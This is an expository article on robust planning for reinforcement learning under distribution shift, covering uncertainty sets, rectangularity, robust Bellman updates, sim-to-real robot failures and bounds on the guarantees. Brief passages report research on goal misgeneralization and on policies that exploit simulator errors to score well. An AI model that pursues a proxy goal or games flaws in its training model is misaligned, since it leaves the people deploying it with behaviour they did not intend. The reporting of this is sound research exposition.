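# Does robust planning over uncertainty sets keep reinforcement learning agents safe under distribution shift?

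## What robust planning promises and which failures it is meant to prevent

A robust Markov decision process is a mathematical model for making a sequence of decisions without knowing exactly how each action changes the situation. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single rule for those changes. The robust version has a set of possible rules, and a planner looks for the way of acting whose worst result over the set is best. The idea comes from operations research. Engineers now use it in reinforcement learning, where a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Much of this learning takes place in simulators because trial and error on a real machine is slow and can wreck it, but every simulator is inaccurate in some way.

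Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, describe what such an error can do. The task was to swing a pendulum hinged to a motorized cart from hanging to upright by driving the cart back and forth on a short track. A controller trained in simulation succeeded there, but on the real cart it switched the motor voltage between −10 and +10 volts in less than a twentieth of a second. The cart slipped as it changed direction, and a plastic wheel broke. The experiment lasted about two seconds. Xu and Tran suspect the causes were signal noise, which their simulator lacked, and a mismatch between the equations and the machine.

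In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) got further in tracing the causes of such a failure. Their four-legged robot, the Minitaur, walked in simulation but fell over immediately on a real floor. In the simulator, motor commands and sensor readings were instantaneous, but on the robot the round trip typically took 15 to 19 milliseconds. The simulated motors also behaved differently from the real ones. After the team corrected both errors, the robot galloped at 1.18 metres per second on the floor, compared with 1.34 in simulation. When they corrected only one, the controllers did not work on the robot.

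### The parts of the problem

The cart example illustrates each part of a Markov decision process. The state is the agent's description of the present situation, here the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The action is what the agent chooses, here a motor voltage. The transition kernel, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every state and action; in the simulator, the equations of motion determine it. The reward is a number the designer assigns to each step, higher when the pendulum is nearer to upright. A policy is a rule for picking actions; Xu and Tran's is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a voltage. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

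A policy's expected return is its total reward, averaged over chance, with later rewards counting for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, defines it for a policy π and a transition kernel P as

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps when the agent follows π and the world follows P, 𝔼 is the average over chance, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight.

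Ordinary planning maximizes this quantity for the nominal model, the single best estimate of the transition kernel from data or a simulator. The resulting policy can fail under distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations or dynamics of training and those of deployment. The sim-to-real gap is the distribution shift between a simulator and the physical system it imitates, although *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) uses the term for the loss of performance on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the difference between simulation and reality from the difference in performance, which is useful because a policy can succeed on a machine that its simulator imitates poorly.

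Training favours whatever behaviour scores well in the model, including behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may reach excellent simulated performance by exploiting these errors. A small modelling error can therefore do more damage than its size suggests.

### From one model to a set

The most common defence in robotics is domain randomization, which trains an agent across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters and maximizes its average return. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used it for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, hoping the real world would look like "just another variation", and the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

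In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the dynamics of a simulator to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including masses, friction, damping and the time between actions. A network trained without randomization failed all ten trials on the real arm. With randomization, the same type of network succeeded in about two thirds of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28. The samples are small, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

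A policy with a high average return can still do badly in some conditions. Suppose a robot that carries medicines through a hospital can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns a return of 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, where the robot skids, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. If four in five simulated floors are dry, the fast policy averages 8, so domain randomization selects it. Robust planning compares the worst cases, 0 and 6, and selects the slow policy.

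In general, the designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫, the collection of transition kernels against which the policy needs protection. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over all kernels in the set. The robust policy is the one with the highest robust value:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

One can read the formula as a game in which the planner chooses a policy knowing that an adversary will see it and pick the most damaging kernel in the set. Some objectives fall between this worst case and the average. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, mentions EPOpt, which optimizes the conditional value at risk over a collection of models, that is, the average return in the worst fraction of them.

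In exchange, the planner gets a lower bound on expected return. If the true kernel lies in the set, the policy's expected return in the real world is at least the robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over the set. Grand-Clément extends this to sets built from random data. If such a set contains the true kernel with probability 95 percent, the policy's expected return is at least its robust value with probability at least 95 percent. Because the bound applies to the expected return, a single run can still fall below it.

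Guaranteeing a minimum level of performance means giving up some performance in easier conditions. The slow hospital robot gives up 4 points on every dry floor. Tan and colleagues saw the same trade-off in simulated tests of the Minitaur, where controllers trained with randomization had a lower average return and a smaller spread than controllers trained without it. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that the caution of worst-case training is worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and wastes performance otherwise. Sometimes a more accurate model is enough on its own. Xu and Tran also trained a second controller, which only had to keep the pendulum balanced once it was up. It went from an accurate simulator to the real cart without randomization and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The same accuracy was not enough for swinging the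 pendulum up, which requires far more violent motion.

In 1973, Satia and Lave studied Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities. The modern form of worst-case planning goes back to *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), a technical report that became a journal article (Iyengar, 2005), and to *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both address the problem that planners estimate transition probabilities from limited data and then ignore the estimation error, although the best policy can be very sensitive to it.

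Nilim and El Ghaoui used the confidence region around the estimate as the uncertainty set, and showed that a worst-case version of the usual step-by-step calculation solves the problem with only modestly more computation. Iyengar acknowledged that they had the computational results first, but identified the condition that makes the calculation valid. This condition, called rectangularity, is the assumption that the adversary may choose the worst case separately for each state and action. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) still state the objective in this form and credit both 2005 papers in *RobustRLlib*, a software library of 17 robust learning methods.

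### Five ways to fail under shift

The formula takes the minimum only over transition kernels, but other things can also differ between training and deployment. Failures therefore fall into five kinds, according to whether the designers' model could represent what went wrong. All five can occur in the hospital robot.

Robust planning is meant to handle changes in the dynamics that stay within limits the designers foresaw. For example, fresh wax makes the corridor slippery, but no more slippery than the smoothest floor they planned for. Tan and colleagues set such limits for the Minitaur robot: a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, a delay of 0 to 40 milliseconds, and a battery voltage between 14.0 and 16.8 volts. For quantities they could measure, such as the delay, they added a small margin to the measured values. For friction, they used the typical range for rubber feet on carpet.

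The dynamics can also change beyond the limits of the uncertainty set. Suppose a pipe leaks in the loading bay overnight and the ramp freezes. If the set includes no surface that slippery, the robust value is no longer a lower bound on the policy's return, though the policy may still cope. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that randomization helps within or near the variations seen in training, but carries no guarantee for arbitrary conditions.

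Often the cause of failure is physics that the simulator lacks altogether, and widening a parameter's range may not account for it. In *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed robots handling objects, unexpected slipping was the main failure on real hardware. Real cardboard gives way at its surface and edges, but the simulator treated it as rigid. Similarly, in the Minitaur experiments, when Tan and colleagues added random pushes during training but left the faulty motor model and the missing delay in place, the controllers still did badly on the robot.

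A third possibility is that the state description omits something. The hospital robot's state includes its position and speed but not its battery's condition, so the same command in the same state produces a fast start in the morning and a slow one at night. Aljalbout and colleagues use batteries as an example, noting that voltage limits the force a motor can deliver and varies with load, temperature and age, yet simulators rarely include it. Omitting the battery's condition breaks the Markov assumption, because what happens next depends on the robot's history as well as its recorded state. No single kernel over the robot's states is then true, so it is unclear what it would mean for the uncertainty set to contain the true kernel.

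Whether a change counts as foreseen depends on the modeller. Tan and colleagues varied the battery voltage, so their limits cover part of the problem. But they drew their physical parameters at the start of each simulated run, and a real battery's voltage also drops during a run, when the robot works hardest.

The trained policy may also pursue the wrong goal. Throughout training, the pharmacy stood at the end of the corridor. When the hospital moves it, the robot still steers around every trolley but delivers the medicines to the end of the corridor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralization, and distinguished it from a loss of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. In one video game example, an agent that had always found its coin at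 the right-hand end of the level generally ignored coins placed elsewhere and ran on to the end. Including a wider range of floors in the uncertainty set would not have prevented the hospital robot's failure. "Go to the pharmacy" and "go to the end of the corridor" earn the same return on every one of those floors, so optimizing for the worst case gives the robot no reason to learn one goal over the other.

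The remaining failures are harms missing from the reward. The designers reward quick deliveries, and the robot passes patients on crutches at full speed. Robust planning measures the worst case in units of reward, so a harm the reward omits doesn't lower any policy's score under any kernel. The broken cart is partly an example of this. Xu and Tran's reward penalized leaving the centre of the track, speed, a pendulum away from upright and high voltage, but not switching the voltage quickly, which broke the wheel. Their remedy combined domain randomization with a filter that smooths the voltage before it reaches the motor.

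Designers can also set a limit on expected accumulated harm, separate from the reward. The limit covers only harms that someone thought to list, and even for those, domain randomization, which trains a policy on its average performance across simulators, may not be enough. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet a policy trained this way exceeds the limit in the real environment.

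Chen and colleagues instead sort shifts by where they enter: observations, actions, dynamics, reward and cost, delays in the control loop, or the meaning of the task. This helps engineers build tests, because they can disturb each part in turn. But someone who has to approve the hospital robot receives a trained policy and its robust value. They have to decide which of the five failures that value covers, and what must be true of the uncertainty set, the state description, the learned goal and the reward before they can rely on it.

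## Choosing the uncertainty set and computing the robust policy

Engineers make most of the decisions that determine a robust value before they run a planning algorithm, which is the most routine part of the work. They estimate a nominal model, then choose a measure of distance between probability distributions and a radius, which limits how far a transition kernel in the uncertainty set can be from the nominal model. They usually also assume rectangularity, which lets them find the worst case for each state and action separately.

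### From a nominal model to a worst case

For example, a robot that carries parcels across a loading yard might have two routes. A delivery earns a reward of 10 on the narrow route along the edge of the dock and 5 on the long route around the yard. A fall on either route ends the delivery with a reward of −100. The engineers record 20 falls in 1,000 runs on the narrow route, so they set its fall probability to 0.02 in the nominal model. Their estimate for the long route is 0.001. The expected returns are 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 for the narrow route and 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 100 = 4.895 for the long route, so an ordinary planner chooses the narrow route.

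To allow for errors in these estimates, the engineers need a distance. A common choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions p and q:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\left|p(s')-q(s')\right|$$

The total variation distance between p and q is the amount of probability that must be moved between outcomes to turn q into p. With a radius of 0.05 on both routes, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.05 from the best outcome, a delivery, to the worst, a fall. The fall probability rises to 0.07 on the narrow route and 0.051 on the other, and the values drop to 2.3 and −0.355, so the narrow route still has the higher value.

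The narrow route has the higher worst-case value for any shared radius up to 0.58, because the two values fall at nearly the same rate. Each 0.01 of probability that the adversary moves lowers the value by 1.10 on the narrow route and 1.05 on the long one. But if the engineers have tested the long route so heavily that they can justify a radius of 0.005 there, its fall probability can rise only to 0.006. Its worst-case value is then 4.37, which is higher than the narrow route's 2.3. The robot and the yard are the same in both cases, so the preferred route changes only because the long route's radius is smaller.

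With the long route's radius at 0.005, the robust policy takes the long route whenever the narrow route's radius exceeds about 0.031. A reviewer can therefore check the choice by judging whether the narrow route's true uncertainty is above or below that threshold, without estimating it exactly.

The choice of distance can also change which route is better. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)), measures changes relative to the nominal probabilities. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.039 lets the adversary raise the narrow route's fall probability from 0.02 to 0.07, as before. On the long route, the same radius allows an increase only from 0.001 to about 0.019, because a fiftyfold increase would be too large a relative change. The long route is then worth 2.97, more than the narrow route.

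| Uncertainty set | Narrow route | Long route | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 7.8 | 4.895 | Narrow |
| Total variation, 0.05 on both | 2.3 | −0.355 | Narrow |
| Total variation, 0.05 on narrow and 0.005 on long | 2.3 | 4.37 | Long |
| Kullback-Leibler, 0.039 on both | 2.3 | 2.97 | Long |

Two teams could therefore each use a single radius for the whole yard and recommend different routes. Kullback-Leibler sets also exclude any next state that has zero probability under the nominal model, and *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) imposes the same restriction on a total variation set.

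### The robust Bellman update

Most tasks take many steps, so an action leads to another state from which the agent has to carry on. Let v(s) be the planner's current estimate of the best worst-case return from state s. The planner starts with any guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly applies the robust Bellman update:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\right]$$

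Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of distributions over next states that the uncertainty set permits for state s and action a. For each action, the adversary picks the distribution with the lowest average value. The planner discounts that average, adds the immediate reward and keeps the best action. Ordinary planning uses the same formula with only one distribution in 𝒫(s,a). With a total variation set, the adversary's choice is easy to compute. The adversary ranks the next states by value and moves probability to the lowest-ranked state, taking it from the highest-ranked states first, until the radius is used up.

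The updates converge because each one brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose v and w differ by at most ε in every state. Under any distribution p, their averages also differ by at most ε, because the probabilities sum to one. Taking the minimum over the same distributions and the maximum over the same actions cannot widen the gap, and the discount factor reduces it to at most γε. Every starting guess therefore converges to the one function that the update leaves unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1 percent of its initial size after 44 updates, and with γ = 0.99 after 459. The robust policy then picks the action that attains the maximum in each state.

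Robust planning takes little more computation than ordinary planning when the states fit in a table. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents algorithms for uncertainty sets defined by two kinds of norm and two kinds of divergence, including Kullback-Leibler. These algorithms are often slower than ordinary planning by only a logarithmic factor, and several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers.

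A robot's positions and speeds don't fit in a table, so engineers approximate v with a formula or a neural network, and the convergence argument may no longer hold. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that fitting an approximation after each robust update can make the estimates diverge, even when the approximation is linear. Their method avoids this for a particular type of uncertainty set and needs only samples from simulators.

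An agent can also plan only from its present state. In *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) sample several next states for each action from the nominal model, then repeat this from each sampled state down to a fixed depth. They compute the worst case at every branching. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the number of states. To simplify the calculation, they assume that every model in the set contains a failure state that the agent can never leave and that gives no reward. On two benchmark problems where the nominal dynamics were wrong, their planner had substantially fewer catastrophic failures than the same planner without robustness.

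### The guarantee and its price

The guarantee takes one step to prove. Let P₀ be the true kernel and π the robust policy. If P₀ is in the uncertainty set 𝒫, then

$$R(\pi,P_0)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$$

because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. The right-hand side is the robust value.

The proof holds for any distance used to define the set and any algorithm used to compute the policy, even if the policy is poor. The only difficulty is therefore ensuring that the set contains the true kernel.

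Engineers can make the condition easier to satisfy by enlarging the set, but this weakens the bound and makes the policy more conservative. Suppose the robot in the yard may also stay parked, for a return of 0. If the engineers apply a single total variation radius above 0.071, the worst-case return is negative on both routes. The robust policy is then to stay parked, so the guarantee still holds but the robot never delivers anything.

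### Estimation error and deployment shift

One source of uncertainty is that engineers estimate probabilities from a limited number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an interval around an estimated probability that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With N independent samples, the interval extends on either side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

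For 10,000 simulator runs at 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of about 0.014. With only two outcomes, as in the yard, the half-width can serve directly as a total variation radius. A radius of 0.05 takes about 740 runs, and a radius of 0.005 takes about 74,000. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it holds for any probability. Ten falls in 10,000 runs give a much narrower exact 95 percent interval, from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

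The uncertainty set must contain the true probabilities for all states and actions at once, so its radius must be somewhat larger than for a single state-action pair. For 1,000 pairs, each with two outcomes and 10,000 samples, the half-width rises from 0.014 to 0.023.

None of this measures the distance between the simulator and the real yard. More runs give a more precise estimate of the simulator's fall probability, but that is the wrong probability if the simulated dock is dry and the real one is wet. A million runs would shrink the interval to ±0.0014. With that as the radius, the uncertainty set would very probably contain the simulator's own kernel but could easily miss the real one.

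Li and colleagues draw the same distinction. The number of observations determines a suitable radius only when deployment matches the conditions under which the data were logged. When a season changes, a supplier fails or a policy moves from a simulator to a machine, the radius has to cover errors in the model's structure.

The radius then has to come from domain knowledge, which Li and colleagues argue can be hard to express as a radius. Their example is a warehouse where daily customer arrivals follow a Poisson distribution. Suppose the manager knows that the simulator's average rate is wrong by at most one customer a day. If the simulator assumes 1 customer and the truth is 2, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.39. If the simulator assumes 100 and the truth is 101, it is 0.005. The same limit on the error thus corresponds to radii that differ by a factor of nearly 80.

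In a case this simple, the manager knows the simulator's rate and can calculate the divergence, but the resulting set contains much more than Poisson distributions with plausible rates. With a simulated rate of 1 and a radius of 0.39, the adversary can make ten or more customers arrive on about one day in 30. At the highest rate the manager considers possible, 2 a day, this happens about once in 21,500 days. The policy would therefore stock up for crowds that are far more frequent than the manager believes they could be.

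Li and colleagues propose building the set from a list of complete models instead. For the warehouse, these might be simulators of low, normal and peak demand. In each state, the adversary may use any weighted average of the listed models, so the set is larger when the models differ more. A manager can more easily judge whether a peak season is plausible than whether a divergence of 0.39 is. However, a steady rate halfway between normal and peak isn't a weighted average of the two models, because averaging them means switching between them at random, which produces more variable demand. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover that rate, although a policy that copes with both normal and peak demand will probably cope with it.

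When the models differ by a continuous quantity, designers again have to choose a radius, but it applies to the distribution of that quantity. Li and colleagues describe a drone whose designers have weather records. The adversary chooses a distribution of wind conditions within some divergence of the recorded one, and the equations of flight determine how the drone moves in that wind. The radius therefore limits how much the weather can change, and every kernel in the set is consistent with the equations of flight.

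A radius can also have a direct meaning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) studies policies that decide at monthly visits whether to treat a patient. Its radius is the expected fraction of months in which the adversary controls how the patient responds, so a doctor could judge whether a given value is reasonable. The study also separates the training radius from the evaluation radii and tests every policy at a range of radii, which shows how quickly performance falls as the assumed conditions get worse.

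Testing at several radii is worthwhile because robust training may help only when the radius is about right. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard robust method had an advantage only when the actual disturbance matched its radius. That study was promoting a rival method, so its comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to the standard one, but the yard example shows how such a result can arise. Experiments often avoid the problem of finding the right radius. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, the experimenters set the true probability of slipping and then chose a radius large enough to include it. This tests the planning algorithm fairly, but engineers in the field don't know the true probability.

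### Why planners assume rectangularity

The robust Bellman update computes the correct worst-case value only if the adversary can choose independently for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity.

Rectangular uncertainty sets can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a drone flies to a site and back. Each leg uses 10 units of battery in still air, 14 against the wind and 6 with it. In any steady wind of that strength along the route, the round trip uses 20 units. A rectangular set also includes the case where the wind blows against the drone on both legs, which uses 28. If the battery holds 24, the planner rules out the trip even though the drone could complete it in any such steady wind.

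*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that rectangular planning assumes everything takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens. The best reply is that conditions such as wind can change during a run, and an adversary that chooses afresh at every step represents such changes. The treatment study uses this form of the model because a patient's response may shift from month to month. Rectangularity is therefore reasonable for conditions that change during a run and too pessimistic for those that are unknown but fixed.

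Rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state, also makes planning tractable. Grand-Clément proves that for general convex sets, finding the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. On a non-rectangular set, the update still converges, but to the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. The resulting bound is valid but may be unnecessarily low. Grand-Clément also shows that, for a convex set, the update gives the right value for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is rectangular.

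That condition still allows links between the actions available in the same state. Sets with such links are called s-rectangular, and those without them (s,a)-rectangular. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent in effect repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the adversary may choose separately for each door, it makes both fail, and the robust value is 0. If it has to pick one of the two possible worlds, a policy that chooses at random gets the reward half the time, for a return of 2.37 with γ = 0.9.

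That is the best a policy without memory can do, and the s-rectangular version of the update finds it. An agent with memory can try one door, see what happens and use the right one from then on, which guarantees 4.29. The update misses this policy because it searches only over policies that depend on the current state. When the world is fixed and the agent can learn about it, the robust value can therefore be far below what the agent can achieve.

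Ho and colleagues use s-rectangular sets, in which all the actions in a state share one budget of deviations, and they note that this typically improves the resulting policy, for example when the set comes from data. Li and colleagues warn against imposing such links when the process that generates the data doesn't imply them. Suppose the adversary in the loading yard has a total of 0.05 to divide between the two routes, instead of 0.05 for each. The best policy is then to take the narrow route at random 49 percent of the time, and the robust value rises from 2.3 to 3.63. But rain makes both routes slippery, so the yard justifies neither the shared budget nor the higher value.

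### Limiting the adversary

Mannor and colleagues let the adversary deviate from the nominal model at most D times. Setting D to zero gives ordinary planning, and allowing a deviation at every step gives rectangular robust planning.

How hard the robust policy is to compute depends on when the adversary commits to its deviations. If it must choose in advance which states will deviate, the problem is NP-hard, even when the alternatives in each state lie on a line segment. If it chooses as the run unfolds and the agent notices each deviation afterwards, the problem is tractable. The planner adds the number of deviations remaining, d, to the state and works backwards from the last step. At each step, the adversary either follows the nominal model and keeps d, or deviates and reduces d by one, whichever is worse for the agent. This works only if the agent can recognize a deviation, as a helicopter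 pilot can recognize a storm.

To choose D, Mannor and colleagues prove a bound on the number of deviations when they occur independently. If each of 100 days has a 5 percent chance of a deviation, the bound implies at least a 95 percent chance of no more than 11 deviations. They tested the idea in a simulated shop that usually has about 10 customers a day but occasionally has a rush of 20. With D near the expected number of rushes, their policy did about as well as the best policy computed with the probability of a rush known. Planning for no rushes or for a rush every day did worse. The rushes in this test were independent, as the bound requires. Bad days that share a cause, such as a week of ice in the loading yard, could exceed the budget much more often than the bound suggests.

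Factor models are meant to represent shared causes directly. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) models each distribution over next states as a weighted average of a few underlying distributions, called factors. The weights are fixed, and the adversary may alter each factor within its own set. Altering one factor changes the transitions in every state that uses it, so the adversary cannot choose each state's transitions independently. In two numerical examples, the resulting policies did better than policies from s-rectangular sets, both in the worst case and under the nominal model.

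That improvement in the experiments must have come from comparing sets of different shapes and sizes, because linking the states did not itself reduce the pessimism. In the later notes, Grand-Clément shows that when rewards don't depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, a policy has the same worst case over a factor set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing it. The most damaging version of a factor is the one that leads to the lowest-valued states on average, and it is the same wherever the factor appears. The adversary therefore never faces a conflict like the one in the drone example, where a wind that hurts on the way out helps on the way back. When rewards do depend on the next state, the links can matter, but finding the worst case is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

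A more modest remedy keeps the uncertainty set unchanged and chooses among the policies that share the highest robust value. These policies can perform very differently when conditions are better than the worst case. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) observe that the wind doesn't depend on a drone's policy, so judging policies by the worst wind alone is too narrow. They look for a robust policy that is also best-effort, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets.

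One algorithm first finds all policies with the highest robust value. Among these, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable kernel. If several remain, it compares how fast their returns change as conditions move away from the worst or best case.

They tested the method on a grid where a robot could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed probability of slipping, and the other had an unknown probability that could be as high but no higher. Both had the same worst case, but the second was never worse and could be better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, largely chose whichever option came first in its input. It picked the better option in 85 to 90 percent of states when that option came first, and in 21 to 23 percent when it came second. With the extra step, the policy used the better option in every state. On a grid of 10,000 states, the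 step increased the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds.

The method does not lower the worst-case value, but it helps only when policies tie exactly for the best one. In the loading yard, the narrow route has a worst-case value of 2.3 with a radius of 0.05, and the long route has a worst-case value of 4.37 with a radius of 0.005. The robot therefore still takes the long route, even though the narrow one earns almost 3 more under the nominal model. Abate and colleagues plan to look next at policies whose worst-case values are close to the best.

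## Checking whether the deployment environment lies inside the set

The guarantee of a robust policy holds only if the uncertainty set contains the true transition kernel. Engineers cannot confirm this directly because they do not know the true kernel, but they can look for signs that the set excludes it. Some sets rule out a dangerous event however large their radius is. Others come close to the true kernel without containing it, and over a long run the agent can lose most of the guaranteed return even when the gap is small.

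### Dangers that no radius includes

Suppose the simulator of the loading yard treats the kerb along the dock as a solid wall. The simulated robot then never falls on the narrow route, so the nominal probability of a fall is 0. But the real kerb is a few centimetres high, and a fast robot can climb it.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal model is infinite for any kernel that gives a fall a positive probability, because the formula divides by the nominal model's probability of a fall, which is zero. A Kullback-Leibler set with a radius of 0.039, 1 or 1,000 therefore contains only kernels in which the robot never falls, and the robust value of the narrow route is 10, the full reward for a delivery.

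A total variation set with a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary move 0.05 of the probability from a delivery to a fall, even though the simulator never produced a fall. The worst-case value is then 4.5. The set can include falls only if the model has a state for a robot that has fallen off the dock, because no choice of distance can add a missing state.

The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the states are, by multiplying each amount of probability by the distance it has to move. If the states are positions and the robot drives half a metre from the edge, a radius of 5 centimetres lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability over the edge. On a route 5 metres from the edge, the same radius allows a fall probability of only 0.01. A Wasserstein set can therefore include a fall that the simulator never produced, while still allowing a higher fall probability for a robot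 that drives closer to the edge.

Ruling out transitions has advantages too. Under total variation, the adversary may move the robot from the far side of the yard to the foot of the dock in a single step, which is physically impossible. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) counts keeping such transitions impossible as an advantage of divergence-based sets. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explicitly assumes that the possible results of an action are known and only their probabilities are unknown. It introduces this assumption for types of set, including Kullback-Leibler sets, that earlier methods could not handle in general.

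A zero probability in the nominal model is harmless if the outcome is physically impossible, but dangerous if the zero comes from a shortcut in the simulator or a small sample. If a robot falls on the long route once in 1,000 runs on average, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 test runs include no fall. A Kullback-Leibler set built from runs without a fall excludes the true kernel, however large its radius. Engineers can avoid this by adding a small imaginary count to every outcome they consider possible, but that doesn't help with outcomes they haven't thought of.

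Many physics simulators are deterministic, which makes the problem worse. If the same state and action always lead to the same next state, every other next state has probability zero, and a Kullback-Leibler set of any radius contains only the simulator itself. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a Kullback-Leibler set centred on the training simulator. They also train on a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, giving more weight to those in which the policy does badly. This widens the range of next states, but only to those that at least one of the simulators can produce, so if all of them have a solid kerb, the policy never encounters a fall in training.

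Engineers can use these zeros as a test by searching the real machine's logs for transitions to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. If they find even one, the true kernel lies outside every Kullback-Leibler set around that model.

### What a narrow miss can cost

Suppose that the set misses the true kernel P₀ but contains a kernel close to it. At every state and action, the total variation distance between the two is at most ε. Rewards lie between 0 and r_max, so the value of any state lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ). Moving ε of the probability from one next state to another can then lower the expected value of the next state by at most εr_max/(1−γ), and discounting multiplies this by γ. The same error can occur at every step, which contributes a further factor of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ). The policy's real expected return therefore satisfies

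$$R(\pi,P_0)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\;-\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The last term comes from the simulation lemma, a standard result that *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards of at most 1, the term equals 99 and the highest possible return is 100, so a robust value of 90 would guarantee nothing.

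The true loss cannot be quite so large. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Lobel and Parr prove a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the model error, because an agent can lose its future rewards only once. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step under every kernel in the set, for a return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. In the real world, each step also has a 1 percent chance of moving it to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Its return is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

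No kernel within 0.01 of the model can do more damage than this. One can run the real process and the modelled one side by side so that they agree at each step with probability at least 0.99. Until they first disagree, the agent loses nothing, and afterwards it can lose at most all its remaining reward. The same calculation gives the largest possible loss for other values of ε:

| ε, the distance at each state and action | Loss allowed by the simulation lemma | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
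|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

Suppose the deployment environment lies outside the set because, at each step, the agent has a probability ε of entering a trap state that the set leaves out. How serious this is depends on how ε compares with 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent's objective covers roughly the next 100 steps, and with ε = 0.01, the agent enters the trap after about 100 steps on average. Engineers who care about long runs therefore need a much more accurate set than a small ε might suggest.

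Trials on the real machine can help put an upper bound on how often a specific failure occurs. After about 3,000 independent steps without a fall, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the machine falls on less than 0.1 percent of steps. This bound applies only to falls, and only under the tested conditions.

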